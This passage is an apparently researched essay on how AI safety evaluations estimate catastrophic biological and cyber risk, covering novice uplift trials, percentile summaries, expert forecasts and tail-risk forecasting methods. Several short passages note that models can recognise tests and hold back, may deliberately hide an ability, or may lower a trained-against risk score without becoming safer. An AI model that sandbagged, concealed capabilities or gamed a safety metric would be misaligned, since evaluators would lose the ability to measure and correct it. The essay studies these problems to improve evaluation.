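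The uncertainty is lopsided because uplift is calculated by dividing by the control group's average, which is small and uncertain. If that group's true average were 20% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would rise to 3.15, but if it were 30%, the uplift would fall only to 2.1. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, since an error of a few points is a larger fraction of 25% than of 63%. Anthropic would have narrowed the range more by adding people to the control group than by adding them to the Claude group.

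The trial also could not have measured an uplift of 5 times, the upper limit, because the control group scored 25%. Even perfect scores from everyone with Claude would have been an uplift of only 4 times. The trial could still show that a model was near the lower limit.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written plan leaves out the laboratory work, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that used harmless materials to model stages of producing a virus. Earlier hands-on studies, such as the Los Alamos pilot described in *Measuring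 skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were much smaller or shorter.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

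Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a companion survey of 77 superforecasters and experts, whose forecasts came to 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

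Other results favoured the group with AI. Its members succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference too was just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that combined results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated an average uplift of 1.42 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped. For the core sequence, it estimated 1.32 times, even though slightly fewer people finished with AI than without, because the AI group's better results on other tasks raised the estimate. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people finished,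 so it deserves less weight than a planned one, though alternative versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

### Three messages from one trial

Imagine a release committee that requires stronger safeguards if there is more than a 5% chance that a model at least doubles novices' success. Its decision could depend on which line of the results it reads:

| Summary | Figure | What the committee would probably do |
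|---|---|---|
| Significance test | No significant difference | Release the model |
| Median uplift | About 1.4 times | Release it, noting some benefit to novices |
| 95th percentile of uplift | About 2.4 times | Require stronger safeguards |

The last two figures come from fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to the credible interval for a typical task. The curve gives an 85% probability that AI helped, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues report, so it is probably close to their distribution. It gives a 13% probability of at least a doubling.

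"No significant difference" is the most misleading of the three rows. The P value means that if AI made no difference, results at least this favourable to it would occur about 76% of the time. A committee could easily misread it as the probability that AI makes no difference. The significance test concerns the core sequence, while the other two rows concern a typical task, but that does not explain why the rows disagree. For the core sequence, the median is about 1.3 and the 95th percentile is about 2.1, and the latter is still above the committee's limit.

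A single percentile would serve the committee well here, but whether the three summaries conflict depends on the limit. If the limit were an uplift of 2.8 times, the chance of exceeding it would be less than 2%, and the committee would release the model whichever summary it used.

### The same models on a different task

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and got a very different result. Their 57 novices worked at computers on difficult biology questions and design problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

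If we treat that interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the uplift has about a 95% chance of being above 2.8 times, compared with less than 2% in the laboratory trial. Anthropic did not set its 2.8 limit for either task, so we use it here only to compare the two. Changing the task made far more difference than choosing between a median and a 95th percentile. Readers could not have learned this from either interval, because each describes only the uncertainty about the result on its own tasks.

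In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis makes the general version of this argument. Batalis treats AI safety evaluations as experiments that rely on proxies, and recommends asking what a test measured and which claims the measurement supports. For example, a model's ability to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. Batalis does not regard this as a fault in the tests, since a sound experiment can still fail to support a broader claim.

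By that standard, Zhang and colleagues showed that AI helped novices answer hard questions, and Hong and colleagues showed that it helped them only modestly, if at all, with laboratory work. Neither trial measured whether novices could carry out an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

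Anthropic called written trials much weaker proxies for the real situation but, to be conservative, used a similar limit for them. The contrast between these two trials supports that choice. If AI helps more on paper than in the lab, as the results suggest, a limit meant for real-world uplift is cautious when a developer applies it to a written test.

### Trials of newer models

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists trained to PhD level wrote a laboratory protocol. Graders checked it for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the procedure fail. The ten people with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, and the 12 with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. People with the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial, but they had four days instead of three, so it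 is unclear whether Opus 4.6 was less useful.

The average number of failures is an awkward summary because a protocol can work only if it has no failures, and nobody produced such a protocol. None of the 12 people with Mythos Preview succeeded. With the uniform prior from the earlier examples, that result gives a 95th percentile of 21% for the share of similar biologists who would succeed with the model.

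In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the help of an unnamed pre-release model. They found no material uplift in biology, although experts rated 19% of the plans written with AI as showing expert-level instruction. They found material uplift in the radiological part of the trial, and Amazon's developers added safeguards and retested the model before its wider release.

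Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either Reflection's model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Because the trial compared two models, it cannot show how much either one helps beyond what novices could do with the internet alone. Reflection wrote that the small sample and an outlier allowed it to conclude only that neither model offers material uplift. But a small sample with an outlier should produce a wide interval, which makes a large uplift harder to exclude.

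| Trial | Models | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Written plan | 2.53 times |
| Hong and colleagues | Frontier models of mid-2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 1.42 times for a typical task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Frontier models of mid-2025 | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | 4.16 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 28 biologists | Written protocol | 6.6 and 4.3 critical failures |
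| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | Unnamed pre-release model | 139 non-experts | Written plan | No material uplift |

### Who took part and how well they used the model

Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They had four hours of training in using AI. A determined attacker might have more skill, more time or better colleagues. The estimated uplift is also an average, so it does not show how much the most capable participants gained.

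Participants had difficulty using the models well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than novices using the same models. People could therefore get more help from AI by learning to use it better, even if the models never improved.

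Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. A committee could include this doubt in its distribution. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the real-world uplift is within a factor of two of the trial's. The median stays at 1.4 times, but the 95th percentile rises from 2.4 to 3.3, and the chance of at least a doubling rises from 13% to 25%. The factor of two is a guess and may be too small, since the results of the laboratory and computer-based trials differed by a factor of about three.

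### Results that arrive late

The laboratory trial began in June 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Four new frontier models came out during it, and participants received GPT-5 with about two weeks left. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which scored 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and two months later Mythos Preview scored 57%. A committee deciding about a model in late 2026 can use the trial to estimate how well novices do without AI, but the trial's upper percentile describes models that developers have since replaced several times.

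Righetti proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, though Righetti considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. If later trials took as long to publish as the first, the latest published results would always be six to twelve months old. Righetti accepts some delay when a company can tighten safeguards after a release, but not when the release can't be undone, as with published model weights.

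Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with a regression that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. This could work for one kind of task, but researchers have few trials to fit it to. Results from the laboratory and computer-based trials also show that a single equation could not cover both kinds of work.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Their proposals include shared libraries of standard tasks, agreed conventions for control groups and fixed versions of the models. Fixing the version makes it clear what a trial tested but prevents researchers from adding newer models halfway through, so the result may be even more out of date. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, offers 33 guidelines drawn from medicine,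 economics and other fields.

### Which side has to prove its case

The 2026 proposals differ on what should happen when the evidence is weak. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant, after a strict correction for testing many measures, and is at least 10% of the scoring range. It must meet both conditions when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to improve an existing one. Under this rule, noisy data count in the model's favour, since a smaller trial is less likely to find a significant difference.

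Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, so they would make each trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters. With the laboratory trial's 6.6% completion rate as the baseline, this would take roughly 45 people per group to detect a fivefold uplift and about 440 to detect a twofold uplift. Before recruiting anyone, developers would therefore have to decide how much uplift is too much.

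When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an uplift above the chosen limit. At the usual 5% level, a model passes only if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval is below the limit. That upper end is very nearly the same as Raftery's 95th percentile. With a limit of 2 times, the models in the laboratory trial would have failed, and the developer would have had to run a larger trial or add safeguards.

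## Models and expert forecasts that turn test results into probabilities of harm

An uplift trial produces a success rate, which is only one input for estimating the probability of a disaster from a model's abilities.

### From a success rate to a year's harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write this chain as a product, in which the expected harm from one kind of attack in a year is N × P × h. N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a successful attempt. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it.

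A capability test mainly provides evidence about P, which is usually not the most uncertain link. The model that solved 12 of 40 tasks had a success rate with a 90% credible interval from 19.9% to 43.1%. Suppose that P is proportional to this rate, and that N and h each have a 90% probability of being between a tenth of their central estimate and ten times it. If all three are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of harm is about 27 times the central estimate. If the developer ran thousands more tasks and learned the success rate exactly, the 95th percentile would still be about 26 times the central estimate.

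P can also be the product of several probabilities. An attack with ten necessary steps works 35% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, but only 11% of the time if each has an 80% chance.

Anterola and colleagues filled in the cyber version of the formula with assumptions they describe as illustrative. For biology, they judged the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, still attempted a numerical estimate for one narrow scenario, in which an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. The model has six inputs: how many people have a given level of training, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would then die. Righetti took the values from case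 studies, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews, then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly pick a random value for each input and record the result.

In the AI scenario, a trial has found that a model enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza, and experts have judged that attack plans made with its help are satisfactory. The scenario assumes no added safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

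| Annual figure | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic without AI, Righetti | 0.02% | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| Chance of an epidemic with AI, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 13% |
| Chance of an epidemic with AI, reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Expected deaths with AI, Righetti | 1,200 | 14,000 | 305,000 |
| Expected deaths with AI, reviewers | 550 | 8,000 | 250,000 |

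The reviewers' median for the chance of an epidemic is fairly close to Righetti's, but their 95th percentile is a quarter of Righetti's. A committee that required the 95th percentile to be below 5% would accept the model based on the reviewers' figures but reject it based on Righetti's.

These percentiles are also easy to misread. The 305,000 is a high estimate of *expected* deaths, averaged over the many years with no epidemic and the few with a terrible one. The 95th percentile of deaths in a single year is probably zero, because the chance of any epidemic is probably below 5%. For someone unsure which rate is right, the chance of an epidemic next year is the average of the possible rates, rather than the median of 1.0%. If we fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to Righetti's median and 95th percentile, that average is about 3.4%.

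The sevenfold increase from 0.15% to 1.0% is probably more reliable than either figure, because both use the same estimates of how likely an attack is to spread. An error in those estimates cancels out of the ratio.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

Developers can collect far more data on how often a released model gives dangerous help, which is one step toward harm, than on attacks. But tests are still far smaller than deployments. If a model handles a million test conversations without a failure, the 95th percentile for its failure rate (with a uniform prior) is about three per million, which would mean about 3,000 failures over a billion conversations.

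In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring how close the model came to failing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. Many queries that a model seems to refuse have a small but positive elicitation probability.

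The method then uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the rarer queries that a large deployment would include.

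Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third each time queries become ten times rarer. One query in 10,000 should therefore reach about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or one in 460, and one query in 100,000 should reach about one in 60. A developer whose 1,000 test queries never produced the instructions could predict that someone in a deployment of 100,000 queries will find a prompt that works about once in 60 tries.

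This forecast is itself an extreme percentile, the 99.999th for a deployment of 100,000 queries, and has no interval around it. Jones and colleagues left uncertainty estimates for later work.

The method was tested on 19 chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

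The average error is less reassuring, at 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor in the thousands on average. Many of the true probabilities were so small that errors this large made little practical difference, but a safety team could not know that beforehand. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, not just one exact sentence, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

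The method assumes that the test queries are a random sample of the queries the model will later receive. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the risk that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, the forecast used 250 prompts to predict the highest risk among 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and was too low by a factor of about 60.

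Random noise doesn't explain why the forecast is too low, because with ten scores it tends to make the forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be far too low when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, since the line describes only prompts like those in the test. Their remedy is to train the model until its worst failures follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by misbehaving later in its reply.

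Other researchers make rare failures common enough to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is one ten-thousandth as likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is about one in 100,000.

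In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme responses in stages. They send a model random prompts, keep the fraction with the most extreme responses, generate variations on those prompts and repeat. If they keep a tenth at each of three stages and 20% of the last batch exceeds a set limit, the estimated probability of exceeding it is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long output. But the probability applies to prompts that a computer assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the results varied substantially with the choice of that other model. They say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

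OpenAI has come closest to testing such forecasts against reality. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that takes past conversations with an older model, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply. The researchers count the misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, compare the forecast with the rate in real traffic. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the study used about 1.3 million conversations and that the median error was a factor of 1.5, though some errors reached about a factor of ten. A forum post with the same title as the paper reports that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 92% of the larger changes for GPT-5.4.

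A forecaster with such a record could publish realistic percentiles for the next model by widening the range around each estimate to match past errors. But the record covers only misbehaviour common enough to appear in past conversations, and the sample probably includes few people planning a biological attack.

### When a test misses a capability

All these methods start from what an AI system did in tests. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when the tests miss some of the system's capabilities.

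They place danger on a single scale and call the model's true level y. Each test can detect one level of danger, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels above y always fail, so the estimate can't be too high. Below y, the tests have a sensitivity r, the rate at which they detect danger per unit of the scale. For the estimate to fall short of y by more than g, every test in the top stretch of length g must have missed. If r is constant, the probability of this is

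exp(−rg)

With r = 2 and g = 1, the probability is e⁻², or about 13.5%. Doubling the sensitivity, r, to 4 would reduce it to 1.8%. If evaluators have few tests for the most dangerous abilities, so that r is only 0.5 in the top unit, the probability rises to 61%.

When r = 2, the formula gives a 5% chance that the estimate falls more than 1.5 units short of the true level. If every true level was equally plausible before the test, the 95th percentile for the true level is therefore the estimate plus a safety margin of 1.5 units. A warning might also come late. When an AI model is half a unit past a capability threshold, tests with r = 2 still have a 37% chance of not detecting this.

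Nobody has measured r for a real set of tests, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would be hard. A single scale also probably can't capture danger, since an AI system can be strong at planning and weak at laboratory troubleshooting. Their model is still useful because it isolates an error that, unlike sampling error, can only lower a score.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example of weak elicitation in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the test cases for one class of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

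No confidence or credible interval would have revealed this. If the first score had been 2 out of 40, the uniform prior would give a 95th percentile of about 15%. A score of 20 out of 400 would give about 7%. The larger test would therefore have made the evaluators more confident in a figure that was wrong by a factor of more than ten.

A model that recognises a test can cause the same error by holding back. Williams and colleagues note that models can generally recognise most evaluations as tests, and they replay real conversations partly for this reason. Errors in the other direction also occur, for example when a model has memorised the answers, but they are less worrying for dangerous capabilities.

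Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one. Taken strictly, that would make any 95th percentile from a capability test meaningless, which seems too strong because a forecaster needs only a probability, not a proof. A developer could record how much each old score rose when someone later found better tools or prompts. If the score at least doubled in three of 20 past evaluations, 15% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next model's score will do the same. Such a record wouldn't help with a model that deliberately hides an ability, because people might never discover its true score.

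### What experts expect

When there is no record to extrapolate from, forecasters can ask experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI models reached certain test results by early 2026.

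The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted protections against jailbreaking and the law required DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders.

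Most participants expected the virology condition to come true after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already met it in April 2025.

Later evidence makes it doubtful that the risk is now 1.5%. For their survey about the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked 77 other forecasters nearly the same question after o3's release. The new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the figure slightly, but the median was again 0.3%. These forecasters may have trusted existing safeguards more, or people who imagine an AI system that can match top virologists may picture something more dangerous than the one that arrived. The second explanation would be a problem for any policy that ties a risk estimate to a future test score.

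The medians also hide wide disagreement. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The institute's chart for the earlier study gives 95% confidence intervals for the group's median, which don't show how far individual experts disagreed.

Forecasters have been wrong in opposite directions on the two questions resolved so far. They expected AI to match the virologists at least five years later than it did, but they overestimated the share of novices with AI who would complete the core laboratory tasks. Only 5.2% did. Virologists' median forecast was the furthest off, at 40%, and superforecasters' was the closest, at 16%. Adjusting the laboratory forecast to correct for experts underestimating AI would have made it worse.

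The trial changed opinions only slightly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, which may partly reflect conformity, since they had all seen the same trial and each other's forecasts.

### Simulating a year of cyberattacks

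Cybersecurity offers more data, because attacks happen every day. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, produced the work with several partners. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

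Murray and colleagues estimated these values for a world without AI from incident data and expert reviews. To estimate how each value would change as AI improved, they measured AI ability with two public sets of 40 security tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, they asked nine security experts, for example, how many attackers there would be if a model could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lay between them. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten inputs at five levels of difficulty, and revised them after a group discussion.

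The team couldn't repeat this for the other eight attacks, so it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A simulation combined the estimates by repeatedly choosing one expert at random, drawing a value for every input from that expert's distributions and multiplying the values. Drawing all the inputs from one expert preserves a pessimist's tendency to be pessimistic throughout. Mixing experts within a draw would have let high and low estimates partly cancel out, making the final distribution too narrow.

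In the model, the AI of late 2025 raised expected annual losses for seven of the nine attacks. Murray and colleagues report each increase as a mean with an interquartile range (the 25th to the 75th percentile). In the ransomware model, a few very large values pulled the human experts' mean above the 75th percentile. A cautious reader who used the 75th percentile would have planned for less than the average loss. In a lognormal distribution, the mean exceeds the 75th percentile only if the 95th percentile is at least nine times the median.

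The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the gap in the estimated increase in total risk could exceed a factor of ten. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts alone, so their risk estimates may be too low.

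In two models, the estimated risk was lower with AI than without it, partly because Claude predicted that clumsy AI tools would hinder attackers. Claude's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the estimates for a world without AI, and removing a long upper tail lowers the mean. For example, if the estimate without AI had a median of 10 and a mean of 30, and the estimate with AI had a median and mean of 12, risk would appear to fall even though the typical outcome had become worse.

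Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They concede that experts find it hard to allow for extreme losses, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount rather than the expected loss. Their simulations could produce that probability without extra work, but it would come from the part of the distribution they trust least.

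### The dispute over false precision

Critics of such models can argue that a figure like "1.0% a year" looks like a measurement but is mostly the result of combining guesses. Because the arithmetic is exact, readers may forget where the inputs came from. Righetti points out that researchers using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions, and that many specialists think terrorism is too rare for purely numerical analysis.

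Unlike storms, attackers also respond to what defenders do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that this quickly makes cyber models based on past data obsolete. A model also covers only the attacks its builders thought of. Murray and colleagues left out entirely new kinds of attack because they had no way to estimate them, so the true 95th percentile for all AI-enabled cyber harm could be far above the sum of their nine expected losses.

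Supporters of numerical estimates reply that people who refuse to give numbers are guessing too. A company that omits safeguards acts as though the exceedance probability were below its cut-off, whether or not anyone has written either number down. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a prediction that uses a word such as "significantly" is also much harder to prove wrong, and therefore much less useful for improving a model. Anthropic's verbal risk ratings have this weakness.

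Written numbers also show where people disagree. Righetti published the model as a web calculator, so a critic who thinks the number of would-be attackers is ten times too high can change that input and see how the estimate changes, which isn't possible when the risk is only described as "low".

The reply is a convincing argument for writing the guesses down, but it doesn't make them accurate. Someone who multiplies six uncertain inputs and reports only a median of 1.0% hides more uncertainty than someone who writes "low, but we are very unsure". The range from 0.15% to 13% more fairly represents what Righetti knows. If a regulator's limit were 1% a year, the risk would be about as likely to be above the limit as below it, which supports Anterola and colleagues' view that the evidence cannot yet justify a threshold.

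### Compared with a weather forecast

Weather forecasters can check their percentiles against outcomes every day, but nobody can do this for AI-enabled catastrophes. An observer who initially considered annual epidemic risks of 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely would need about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1, and the AI models in question would be obsolete long before then.

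A percentile for catastrophic harm therefore deserves less trust than a calibrated weather forecast. It reflects what the builders of a risk model believe, and the gap between Righetti's 13% and the reviewers' 3.3% suggests how much it depends on who they are. A release committee could still use it to see which assumption affects the result most, or to compare two safeguards within the same risk model, where many of the errors cancel out. It would be unwise to release an AI model because its estimated harm at the 95th percentile was just below a limit.

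OpenAI's forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour are much closer to weather forecasts, because each release provides outcomes for many types of misbehaviour within weeks and the typical error so far is small enough to be useful. The extreme-value method is in between, because researchers can check it against large sets of held-out queries, but its worst errors come from kinds of query that nobody thought to collect.

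Forecasters could build a better track record on harm by predicting the links in the chain to harm that they can observe, such as the result of the next laboratory trial or the number of ransomware attacks next year. Parry and colleagues have begun to do this. Their forecasters' median prediction is that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and half of the forecasters gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. That range measures how closely the forecasters agree and is not a prediction interval. If the AI group again had 77 people, chance alone would give the result a standard deviation of about three percentage points, even if 7% were exactly right.
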